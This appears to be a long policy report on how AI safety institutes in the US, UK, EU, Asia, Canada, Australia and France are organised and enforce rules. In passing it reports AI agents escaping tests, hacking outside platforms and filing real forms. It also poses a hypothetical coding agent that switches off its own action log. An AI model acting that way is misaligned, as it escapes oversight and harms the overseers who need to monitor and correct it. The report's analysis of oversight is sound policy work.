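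For a safety lead, the main question is who can read incident reports. Evaluators need them because an incident can reveal a behaviour that every test missed. If reports go only to Michael's department or to the force's leaders, CAISSI may hear about a failure late or not at all, and the officials who hear first will have a stake in the success of America's AI industry. It would be better to send each report to CAISSI automatically and release a public version once that is safe.

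Britain has not solved this problem either. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would help with an attack on a hospital, but would not obviously cover a developer whose model had quietly filed forms with a foreign ministry. Burnham wants an international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly, which would still fall short of a legal duty.

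### The case for keeping a distance

Critics of CAISSI's new arrangement fear that political appointees will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this kind of work. The fear is reasonable, because an administration that has promised to keep America ahead in AI will be reluctant to announce that a leading American model is unsafe.

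A testing body can sit inside the executive branch and still publish its results. Like CAISSI, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is part of the federal government. It crash-tests vehicles and publishes the data, so buyers can find out how a particular car performed, even though the manufacturers are important employers.

Supporters of placing these bodies close to political leaders reply that a distant body is easy to ignore. CAISI had a small budget and a series of short-serving leaders while it was inside a standards agency, and working near the president might bring it more attention and money. AI is also moving so quickly that a finding may be useless by the time it has passed up through a department.

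The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created AISI, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Sunak thought "democratic institutions" should do it. That supports having a public tester, but it doesn't settle how close the tester should be to the prime minister or president. Parliament and Congress are democratic institutions too, and they need to see enough of the results to judge the leader who uses them.

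### What happened in practice

The British record gives some support to the claim that closeness to government brings influence. Few research institutes get the kind of response that AISI got from the prime minister. The day after its directors wrote their November letter to Burnham, he quoted it to a parliamentary committee and announced new measures on AI.

It is less clear that closeness made AISI faster. In April, when the institute still belonged to the science department, two ministers cited its testing of Claude Mythos Preview two days after it published the results. The move to the Cabinet Office may have changed who acted more than how quickly they acted. Burnham also had other reasons to pay attention in November. There was evidence that AI had assisted a recent cyber-attack on the work and pensions department, and he told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than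 in the previous six months combined.

The evidence on money is also mixed. While AISI was still part of the science department, it was already much better funded than CAISSI. The government's latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. When it described the money, the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much was for testing. If most of it goes to defending hospitals, AISI may gain little. In the United States, CAISSI's reported budget was still $10 million in November, though its new reporting line was too recent to have had much effect.

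So far there is little sign that the move has made AISI less outspoken. Within about two weeks, the institute published an account of its own embarrassing accident in July. In October it published an analysis that reflected badly on Anthropic's Mythos 5. But neither document was especially awkward for Burnham. A better test would be a finding that threatened one of his own projects, such as a serious flaw in a model that the Taskforce was about to introduce across the public sector.

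Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The November letter was convenient for him because his own experts explained why the matter was urgent. That does not make their warning wrong, and publishing the full letter let anyone check how he had used it. The Straits Times reported that when he quoted the directors' conclusion to MPs, he included their admission that they "remain highly uncertain". The Downing Street press release left that phrase out and quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Someone who read only the press release would have thought AISI more confident than it was.

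Critics of the American arrangement mostly worry that politicians will play down a risk. The British example shows that politicians can also exaggerate one, particularly if an alarming finding helps an existing plan. A safety lead who has the prime minister's attention may be slow to object to the exaggeration, since it makes the institute seem important.

In the United States, CAISSI lost a director within days in April and had stopped publishing its reports by August. Accounts of staff moving to the White House or answering to it came later, in October and November. CAISSI's place inside NIST therefore hadn't protected it. Somebody in the administration may already have been directing the centre from a distance, or the Commerce Department may have made these decisions by itself. In either case, restoring the staff's formal reporting line to NIST would not be enough to make the centre independent.

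Closeness still carries a risk, because weekly reporting would make it easier for the White House to interfere with staff and harder for outsiders to notice. But the comparison suggests that publication protects a testing body better than distance does. AISI can safely be close to Burnham as long as it keeps releasing results that others can check against his speeches. CAISI has moved closer to power after giving up much of that protection, so the critics have the stronger case in the United States.

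### What a law would change

Officials created CAISI by their own decision, so Lutnick could rename it and give it new priorities in June 2025 without asking Congress. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both bills would have given NIST a centre of this kind by statute, but neither became law before that Congress ended.

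A statute could define the centre's purpose, so that a commerce secretary could not drop a subject such as loss of control just because it had become unpopular. It could also require a permanent director with relevant experience, set a term of several years and require the government to explain any early removal to Congress. The last rule would not have prevented Burns's removal, but the administration would have had to give a reason for it.

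A duty to publish would probably do the most good. Congress could require CAISI to release a summary of each evaluation within, for example, 60 days of the model's launch. A director who thought a result too dangerous to publish could instead send it to the relevant congressional committees with a written explanation. Lawmakers would then know that the report existed, and officials could not suppress it simply by failing to release it.

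Even a well-written law would not solve all of CAISSI's problems. Congress decides on spending separately, so it can authorise $100 million for a centre and then appropriate only $10 million. A president can leave the director's post empty and rely on acting officials. Legal protection against dismissal may also fail. In March 2025 Trump removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. CAISSI's director would be unlikely to have stronger protection.

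A statute would give the centre access to unreleased models only if Congress included a power to demand them, which developers would resist. A law can also become outdated. If Congress had listed the centre's subjects in 2024, it might have covered biological weapons and hacking in detail but said little about AI agents that submit real visa applications during a test. Defining the centre's duties broadly and letting its scientists choose the tests would be safer.

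The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a smaller reform that would not require a new law. It wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to powerful models under Trump's June order. This would give a civilian agency a public role in an otherwise largely secret process. However, a rule created by presidential order can be revoked the same way.

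AISI has no statute of its own either, and its future currently depends heavily on Burnham's interest in it. He moved it between departments with a fact sheet, and his successor could merge, shrink or close it almost as easily. If a law protected the institute, a British government with a large majority could still repeal it, but would first have to defend the decision in Parliament.

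## Safety posts inside a regulator: the European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can legally require a developer to hand over a model for testing, and the European Commission, which the office belongs to, can fine a developer that refuses. The office's British and American counterparts, AISI and CAISI, have neither power. But a safety lead in Brussels must produce evidence that holds up in court, which safety leads at AISI and CAISI rarely have to do.

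Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the EU AI Act, shows that the Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies based in the United States or elsewhere outside the EU.

### Six units and two advisers

The European AI Office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The two that matter most for dangerous models are the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. The other four deal with robotics and research, innovation policy, socially useful AI, and AI in health. The office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser and an adviser on international affairs. Lucilla Sioli was running the office in spring 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The office's duties include encouraging Europeans to use AI, so its head has to balance promoting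 AI against safety, like the officials in charge of Britain's AI Taskforce.

The head of the AI Safety unit is the office's nearest equivalent to a safety lead. The Commission does not appear to have published a full job description, but the office's tasks include building tests of what models can do, identifying models that carry systemic risk, and investigating developers. The head of the unit would most naturally decide which risks the evaluators examine first and when a finding is strong enough to take to the lawyers.

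The Lead Scientific Adviser is responsible for "ensuring scientific rigor and integrity", with a particular focus on testing, in collaboration with the safety unit, according to the vacancy notice quoted in Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The quoted duties do not include managing the evaluators.

The lawyers in the compliance unit presumably connect a finding to a particular duty in the Act, choose which power to use, and make sure the developer gets the hearing and documents it is legally entitled to. They may have to reject a sound experiment as evidence, for example if the evaluators tested a version of a model that nobody ever sold in Europe.

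If the head of the unit wants to act on a test that the adviser considers badly designed, the adviser has no obvious veto. But the lawyers would have good reason to side with the adviser, because the developer's experts would look for the same flaw.

### Posts that stayed empty

Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit had no head for 18 months after the office opened in June 2024. The Commission filled the post in December 2025 with Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy.

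The adviser's post took even longer to fill. The Commission advertised it at the end of 2024 and received dozens of applications, but still had no adviser when Delescluse was chosen a year later. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the choice in 2026, as the EU began to enforce key parts of the Act. Abate is a professor of verification and control, a field that tries to prove that a system will stay within set limits even when its behaviour is partly random. This is a good background for an adviser who has to judge how much a test result proves.

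These vacancies came at a bad time. In 2025 the office was overseeing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers meet their duties under the Act. The office settled many of the code's technical commitments before it had hired either of the two senior people who would judge whether companies were keeping them. Thirteen outside experts led the drafting. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and the office can now check their conduct against it.

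Recruitment has since improved. The office had about 100 staff in May 2025. The following year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave a figure of more than 140 in a parliamentary reply, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. More than 40 of these staff worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI, which has no enforcement duties, has about 200 staff.

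### The Scientific Panel

The office can also call on 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment to a Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after applications closed. They serve two-year terms, and no country may have more than three members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, is also a member.

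artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that members must have no conflicts of interest with AI companies and may not take instructions from anyone. The membership list on the page of the European Commission, last updated in November, still includes Abate. If the Lead Scientific Adviser is still active on the panel, the same person could vote to send the office a warning and then advise it on how to respond. The Commission should make clear whether Abate has stepped back from that part of the panel's work.

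On 9 October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The experts also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The panel then helped to write the office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, to plan its work on evaluations, cyber-attacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

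### When the powers began

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the investigative powers and fines began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Article 113, which sets the starting dates, delayed the fines in Article 101 and left Articles 90 to 93, on alerts, requests, evaluations and measures, to the Act's general starting date.

The EU amended the Act a few days earlier. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the rules for high-risk AI systems the most important change. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the amendments widened the AI Office's enforcement powers. The Commission's updated text marks no amendments to the articles on requests, evaluations, measures or fines, so their wording appears to be unchanged.

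More detailed rules of procedure followed on 10 August, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

### An enforcement case, step by step

Suppose a company sells a coding agent across Europe, and several customers find that the agent has switched off the log of its own actions. Members of the Scientific Panel hear about it.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to set out the facts and the reasons for concern.

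The panel needs only grounds for suspicion, so a few credible customer reports might be enough. The safety unit should then check that the reports concern the same model and that a faulty installation does not explain them. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 gives the office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it. If the office asks for more evidence, the alert does not count as complete until that evidence arrives. The office can also start an investigation without an alert.

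Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess the company's compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The panel can also propose a request if a third of its members support it, but the office may refuse.

The safety unit contributes here mainly by asking precise questions. It should ask how often the agent disabled its log between two dates, which versions did it, when staff first noticed, and what they changed. A broad question such as "Is your agent safe?" would invite a promotional answer. The unit has to explain why it needs each answer, but it does not yet have to prove that anything went wrong.

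Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. It can do this if the developer's answers were not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. In the first case, the safety unit should be able to identify the gap in the answers. In the second, it needs a threat model, which here might describe an agent that hides an intrusion from the company using it.

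The procedural rules allow the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and anything else the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off records that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, to keep the test questions out of the developer's training data. The safety unit must say in advance what access it needs, and it can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil the test.

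The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to run the evaluation. It must consider any contracts they had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the choice. Suitable experts may be hard to find, since many of the best evaluators have worked for or with the big developers. The Commission has some discretion because it only has to take these links into account, but an expert with recent ties would be easy to challenge later.

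**A demand for measures (Article 93).** The Commission can then tell the developer to make changes. It can demand that the developer reduce a systemic risk only if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern". The safety unit therefore has to show that the agent disabled its log under realistic conditions, and explain how this could cause harm across the EU and why the proposed remedy would help.

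The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Any measure must be necessary and appropriate, but the article sets no separate evidence threshold for these harsher steps. The Commission would be unwise to recall a popular product on weaker evidence than it would need for a software fix. The developer can also offer to make changes itself, and the Commission can accept the offer and make it legally binding.

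Under Article 101, the maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 99 sets a higher maximum, 7 per cent or €35 million, for uses of AI that the Act bans outright.

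The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Article 101 requires it to first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These steps do not have to happen in this order. A developer that refuses to answer a request, or sends misleading documents, could be fined without any evaluation. In some cases this makes the safety unit's work much easier, because it only has to prove that a company withheld a document, not that its model is dangerous.

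### Why a good experiment may be weak evidence

Suppose the evaluators get the same result as in the hypothetical AISI case, six disabled logs in 200 runs. A researcher would publish a rate of 3 per cent, with a likely range around it. Other researchers could disagree and run their own tests, and nobody would have to pay anything if the first team was wrong.

The Act requires suspicion at the start, serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and a finding of infringement before a fine. It does not express these standards as percentages, but it requires stronger evidence as the consequences for the developer become more serious. A narrower range around the 3 per cent would still not be enough, because the Commission also has to prove something the experiment did not measure.

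The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but it does not forbid them to make a risky model. To fine the company over the log, the Commission would have to show that the company breached one of these duties at least negligently. An email from March in which an engineer warned managers about the log could therefore be more useful evidence than another thousand test runs. If the company had found the problem itself, reported it and tried hard to fix it, the same six runs might not justify a fine.

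The developer can also examine the case against it. It receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. Evaluators should therefore assume from the start that someone will be paid to find mistakes in their work, and keep records as full as those a ministry should demand from a paid supplier. Good researchers keep most of these anyway, but an informal test that would be fine for a briefing to ministers could cause a legal case to fail.

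A safety lead should not apply the court's standard to everything. If the unit waited to tell Virkkunen about the agent until it could prove negligence, the warning might come months too late. It would be better for the unit to warn her early, say what is uncertain, and keep building the legal file separately.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office started cautiously. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer published by the European Commission, called "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice. In these discussions, the office asks developers how they handle risks and suggests improvements. It planned to use its formal powers where the discussions were not enough.

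The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could give it internal evidence that model tests can't provide.

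Then a series of accidents made the subject more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

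In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, reported that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

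By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a demand for measures or a fine, and the panel had not publicly issued an alert.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these accidents. The Commission argues that developers' duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer during an internal test may never have been put on the market. Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel that advises the office, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

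The safety unit can establish the facts that the legal argument depends on, though it can't settle the argument itself. For example, it could find out whether the escaped model was an early version of one that Europeans can now buy, and whether the company's risk assessment had covered an escape during testing.

An earlier incident may be simpler. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required, and proving this would not take an experiment. However, the incident happened before the power to fine took effect, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission has no right to punish it. The Commission would have a stronger case if the duty to report continued after 2 August.

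### Legal power and slow procedure

Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but it could not refuse an Article 92 demand for the same model without risking a large fine. This gives the AI Office an advantage over AISI, probably even when the office makes no formal demand, because a company has more reason to answer an informal question properly if a formal one may follow.

But so far the EU's law has led only to letters, while the voluntary British system has produced test results. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos Preview before the AI Office could demand it. It would be fairest to compare the British system with what the office does over the next year, since the office's powers are only four months old. Its slow hiring is harder to excuse, because the EU had known since 2024 when those powers would begin.

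*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has the powers it needs but lacks resources, expertise and political backing. Backing matters because the safety unit can prepare a case, but the Commission decides. In September, the Commission's leaders were still weighing how tougher regulation might disadvantage Europe if other countries did not follow.

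Formal procedure also adds delay. The rules set no deadline for finishing a case. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. A fine imposed years later might still deter the company, but it would not affect the model that caused the problem.

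If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can act faster by ordering interim measures on a "prima facie finding" of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. It could use them to keep a model off the market before it opens a full case. A safety lead would most want this power in an emergency. It may also be the easiest to challenge, because it comes from the procedural rules of July 2026 and the Act's articles on requests, evaluations, measures and fines do not mention it. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself the power without lawmakers' approval.

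The hearings and deadlines do have benefits. An evaluator can misread a test, and a mistaken recall could cost a company billions and disrupt thousands of its customers. Making the office show its evidence to the developer should catch some of those mistakes. It also gives the safety lead some protection from politicians, since a commissioner who wanted to exaggerate a finding would have to defend it to people who had seen the evidence.

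The office's shortage of testers is a bigger problem than its procedure. In an open letter in November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the Act's toughest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims. That would take evaluators, but a unit of about 40 people already has to write questions, read the answers of more than 30 companies and follow up on the summer's accidents.

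The office should order an evaluation of at least one model soon, even if the test is modest. Article 92 already gives it grounds to do so if OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers are incomplete. The safety unit would learn how long compelled access takes, and the lawyers would learn which of the evaluators' habits cause trouble in a legal file. It would be much worse to learn either during an emergency.

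## Safety institutes in Asia, Canada, Australia and France, and their joint testing

Outside Britain, the United States and the EU, governments have mostly built their AI safety institutes on existing organisations. Japan used a technology agency, South Korea a state research laboratory and Singapore a university centre, while France and India linked several bodies. The host organisation largely determines whether a safety lead has evaluators to direct and how many people a finding passes through before it reaches a minister.

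The table compares the bodies in eight countries. The year after a name is one in which that person held the post, so some people may have left since.

| Country | Host and design | Head | Who runs the tests | Route to policy officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Coordinating office at the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Executive director Akiko Murakami (2025) | A small staff, with public research institutes | Meetings with the ministries that take part |
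| South Korea | Institute inside ETRI, a state research laboratory | Director Kim Myung-joo (2025) | Researchers at the institute | Through the science ministry |
| Singapore | Institute at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre | Executive director Lam Kwok Yan (2025) | University researchers and government technologists | Through the government's digital agency |
| Canada | Office in the innovation ministry that pays for research | Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot co-direct the main research programme (2025) | The National Research Council and academics with grants | Directly to the host ministry |
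| France | Network of four existing bodies | Two government offices steer it jointly | The member bodies | Through the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry |
| India | Hub in the IT ministry, with universities as "spokes" | The ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Universities and other partners | Through the IT ministry |
| Australia | Team inside the industry and science department | General manager Kate Conroy (2026) | In-house specialists, with the science agency CSIRO | Advice to ministers and regulators |
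| China | Association of laboratories, universities and state think tanks | No single official | Members, separately from the regulator | Members advise ministries |

Budgets are harder to compare, because France, India and China spread the work over organisations that also do other work. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Singapore's centre started with S$50 million in 2022, two years before it took on the safety role. Australia has budgeted A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year, according to Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. AAP's *AI on a budget* puts the British institute's budget at $120 million a year, about 16 times Australia's yearly average.

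### Japan: an office that coordinates ministries

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Its main job is to get ministries and public research bodies to agree on how to evaluate AI systems. The institute's safety lead can find the right expert almost anywhere in government, propose guidance that several ministries will use, and speak for Japan abroad, but cannot order a ministry to follow the guidance or a developer to hand over a model.

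This design suits work that needs people from several places for a few weeks. In a joint test of AI models in ten languages, described below, Japan's National Institute of Informatics supplied some questions, and Japanese reviewers read the models' answers. The reviewers disagreed with the automatic marker on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language. An official relying on the marker alone would have had a poor idea of how safe the models were in Japanese.

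A coordinating office would find it harder to test an unreleased model in secret with a week's notice, because it would need its own evaluators and an agreement with the developer. The Japanese government seems to want more of both. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that in June 2026 the government proposed working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. Officials were revising a national AI plan that was only six months old, with Claude Mythos and AI-assisted hacking in mind.

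### South Korea and Singapore: institutes inside laboratories

In *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025), Kim Myung-joo said that South Korea's institute was developing its own tools and datasets to test Korean AI products. It was also working with Britain and Singapore on deepfakes, multilingual tests, and the security of multi-agent systems.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Korean team varied an AI agent's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The team tested the agent five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant change in how safely it behaved. The team also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, though one large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud tasks. The team could not tell whether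 that model was less safe or the automatic grader had made mistakes.

This work is useful, and a policy office would have struggled to do it, but it is far removed from the decisions ministers have to make. The lead of a hosted institute has to connect the two through the ministry that oversees the laboratory. ETRI's own development of AI technology also creates a possible conflict of interest. A Korean safety lead may have to criticise a system that colleagues helped to build.

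The Singapore AI Safety Institute has used its technical staff to become the network's main organiser of tests. It ran most of two joint exercises on Moonshot, a free testing toolkit, and wrote the instructions for other countries' reviewers. It then looked more closely at one problem found in those exercises. Its paper *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a test of whether agents leak private data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. For example, an agent might send a customer's details to the wrong person because it failed to identify who was supposed to see them.

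### Canada: paying outside researchers

Canada's institute and the American centre are both abbreviated to CAISI, so readers of documents from 2025 can easily confuse them. The Canadian institute is part of the innovation ministry but pays others for much of its research. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, gives grants to academics who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on questions that officials set.

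The safety lead can therefore draw on some of the world's best AI researchers without hiring them. For example, CIFAR has funded a group that studies how courts can protect themselves from AI-generated evidence. But the lead can't make a professor with a grant set other work aside to answer a minister's urgent question, so Canada needs the Research Council for such questions.

A funder also has to decide what its researchers may publish. In an essay for other evaluators, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.

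### France and India: networks of existing bodies

France created the INESIA network in January 2025. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and a government unit that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it with the economy ministry.

The French lead can choose a tester who already knows the subject, and each member keeps its own reputation and expertise. But every test relies on staff borrowed from the members. If the cybersecurity agency is dealing with an attack on a hospital, an AI evaluation will probably have to wait. INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something, which seems to suit its own position well.

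In the third joint exercise, French evaluators improved the instructions for the AI model that marked the results. The model originally had to judge whether each task was malicious, although the organisers already knew. The evaluators removed that question and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed. The added question matters because an agent that cannot open a file may look as if it has safely refused to steal it.

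India announced its institute in January 2025, with the IT ministry coordinating work done at universities. Its wider IndiaAI programme had already chosen university teams to work on subjects such as making a model forget particular data. The ministry also funds the projects, which should give the institute's lead more influence over the members than a French lead has. But university projects often take years, so the lead, like Canada's, would still need some evaluators who could answer quickly.

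### Australia: a small team inside a ministry

Australia's institute is a team in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, an arrangement that fits none of those four designs. More is public about how officials set it up because the department released a briefing to ministers. According to the department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a senior official cleared that briefing on 24 November 2025, the day before the government announced the institute. Officials planned to start testing advanced models in-house by 30 April 2026. They warned that hiring staff and buying computer systems would take months and slow down over the summer holidays.

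Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work in the Royal Australian Air Force, became head of Australia's institute in 2026. The government did not announce her appointment publicly, and Senator David Pocock asked why, AAP reported. Industry minister Tim Ayres defended the arrangement, telling senators that the institute would stay in the department, "much like" the British and Canadian ones, and would give advice but not regulate, according to Shepparton News. The comparison with Britain no longer holds, because AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July.

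Australia's AI Safety Institute lists support for regulators as one of its three goals. If the privacy regulator suspected that a company's AI agent was exposing medical records, Conroy's team could test the agent or ask for help from CSIRO or the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Conroy could not order the company to do anything, and the regulator would decide whether it had broken existing privacy law.

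The testing described on the Australian institute's website was done jointly with other countries, most of it before the institute existed. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from Data61, a data science unit of CSIRO. Australia could therefore contribute good evaluators before it had a safety institute, but it had no one responsible for turning their results into advice.

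At a forum in August 2026, Conroy outlined plans to deal with both immediate harms, especially to marginalised people, and the risks of the most advanced systems. The ADM+S Centre, a university research centre that studies automated decision-making, questioned whether the institute had enough money. The question seems fair, because the institute's budget of A$3.5 million for its first financial year would pay for perhaps 15 specialists and very little computing.

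The institute had replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was expected to develop mandatory rules. The government then changed its approach, and on 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Companies will have to report security breaches and accept independent checks of their most advanced models. An OpenAI model had earlier breached an Australian government website.

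If the regulator relies on the institute for those checks, Conroy's evaluators will need to keep records as careful as those the EU's AI Office must keep for court. If the regulator hires its own evaluators, two small teams may compete for the same few specialists. Australia would probably do better with one technical team serving both the regulator and the institute, as long as only the regulator decides on penalties.

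### China: what outsiders can check

China's nearest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its members launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association represents Chinese AI safety research abroad, but it is not a regulator and has no evident power to make a developer change a model.

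Its main members depend on public money or report to public bodies, and some of their experts advise the government. These ties mean that a researcher who found something embarrassing to the government would have little protection, though they don't make every paper the members publish a government statement.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the legal power over chatbots offered to the Chinese public. A company generally has to assess a chatbot's security and register it before release. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. British law requires no such check. But the Chinese questions mostly test what a model says, including about politics, and would not show whether it could take over a company network.

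Some Chinese researchers do study those dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models on hacking, biological risks, deception and the ability to copy themselves. The lab set "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks, and found that no model had crossed a red line.

Outsiders can read the methods, download many Chinese models and repeat the tests, as the American centre has done with models from DeepSeek. They can't see what the laboratory told ministers privately, which results it held back, or why the regulator approved a particular product. A foreign safety lead should therefore trust a Chinese result to the extent that others can reproduce it, which is also a sensible rule for results from American companies.

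### The international network

The national bodies compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). India and China are not members.

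The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States. For their first meeting, in San Francisco, members ran a trial joint test on a single model to learn how countries could test together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a "proof-of-concept".

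Elizabeth Kelly, who chaired the network, left the US institute in February 2025, and the chair stayed empty for months. In July, members meeting in Vancouver elected Oliver Ilott, then director of AISI, to take over as chair in November.

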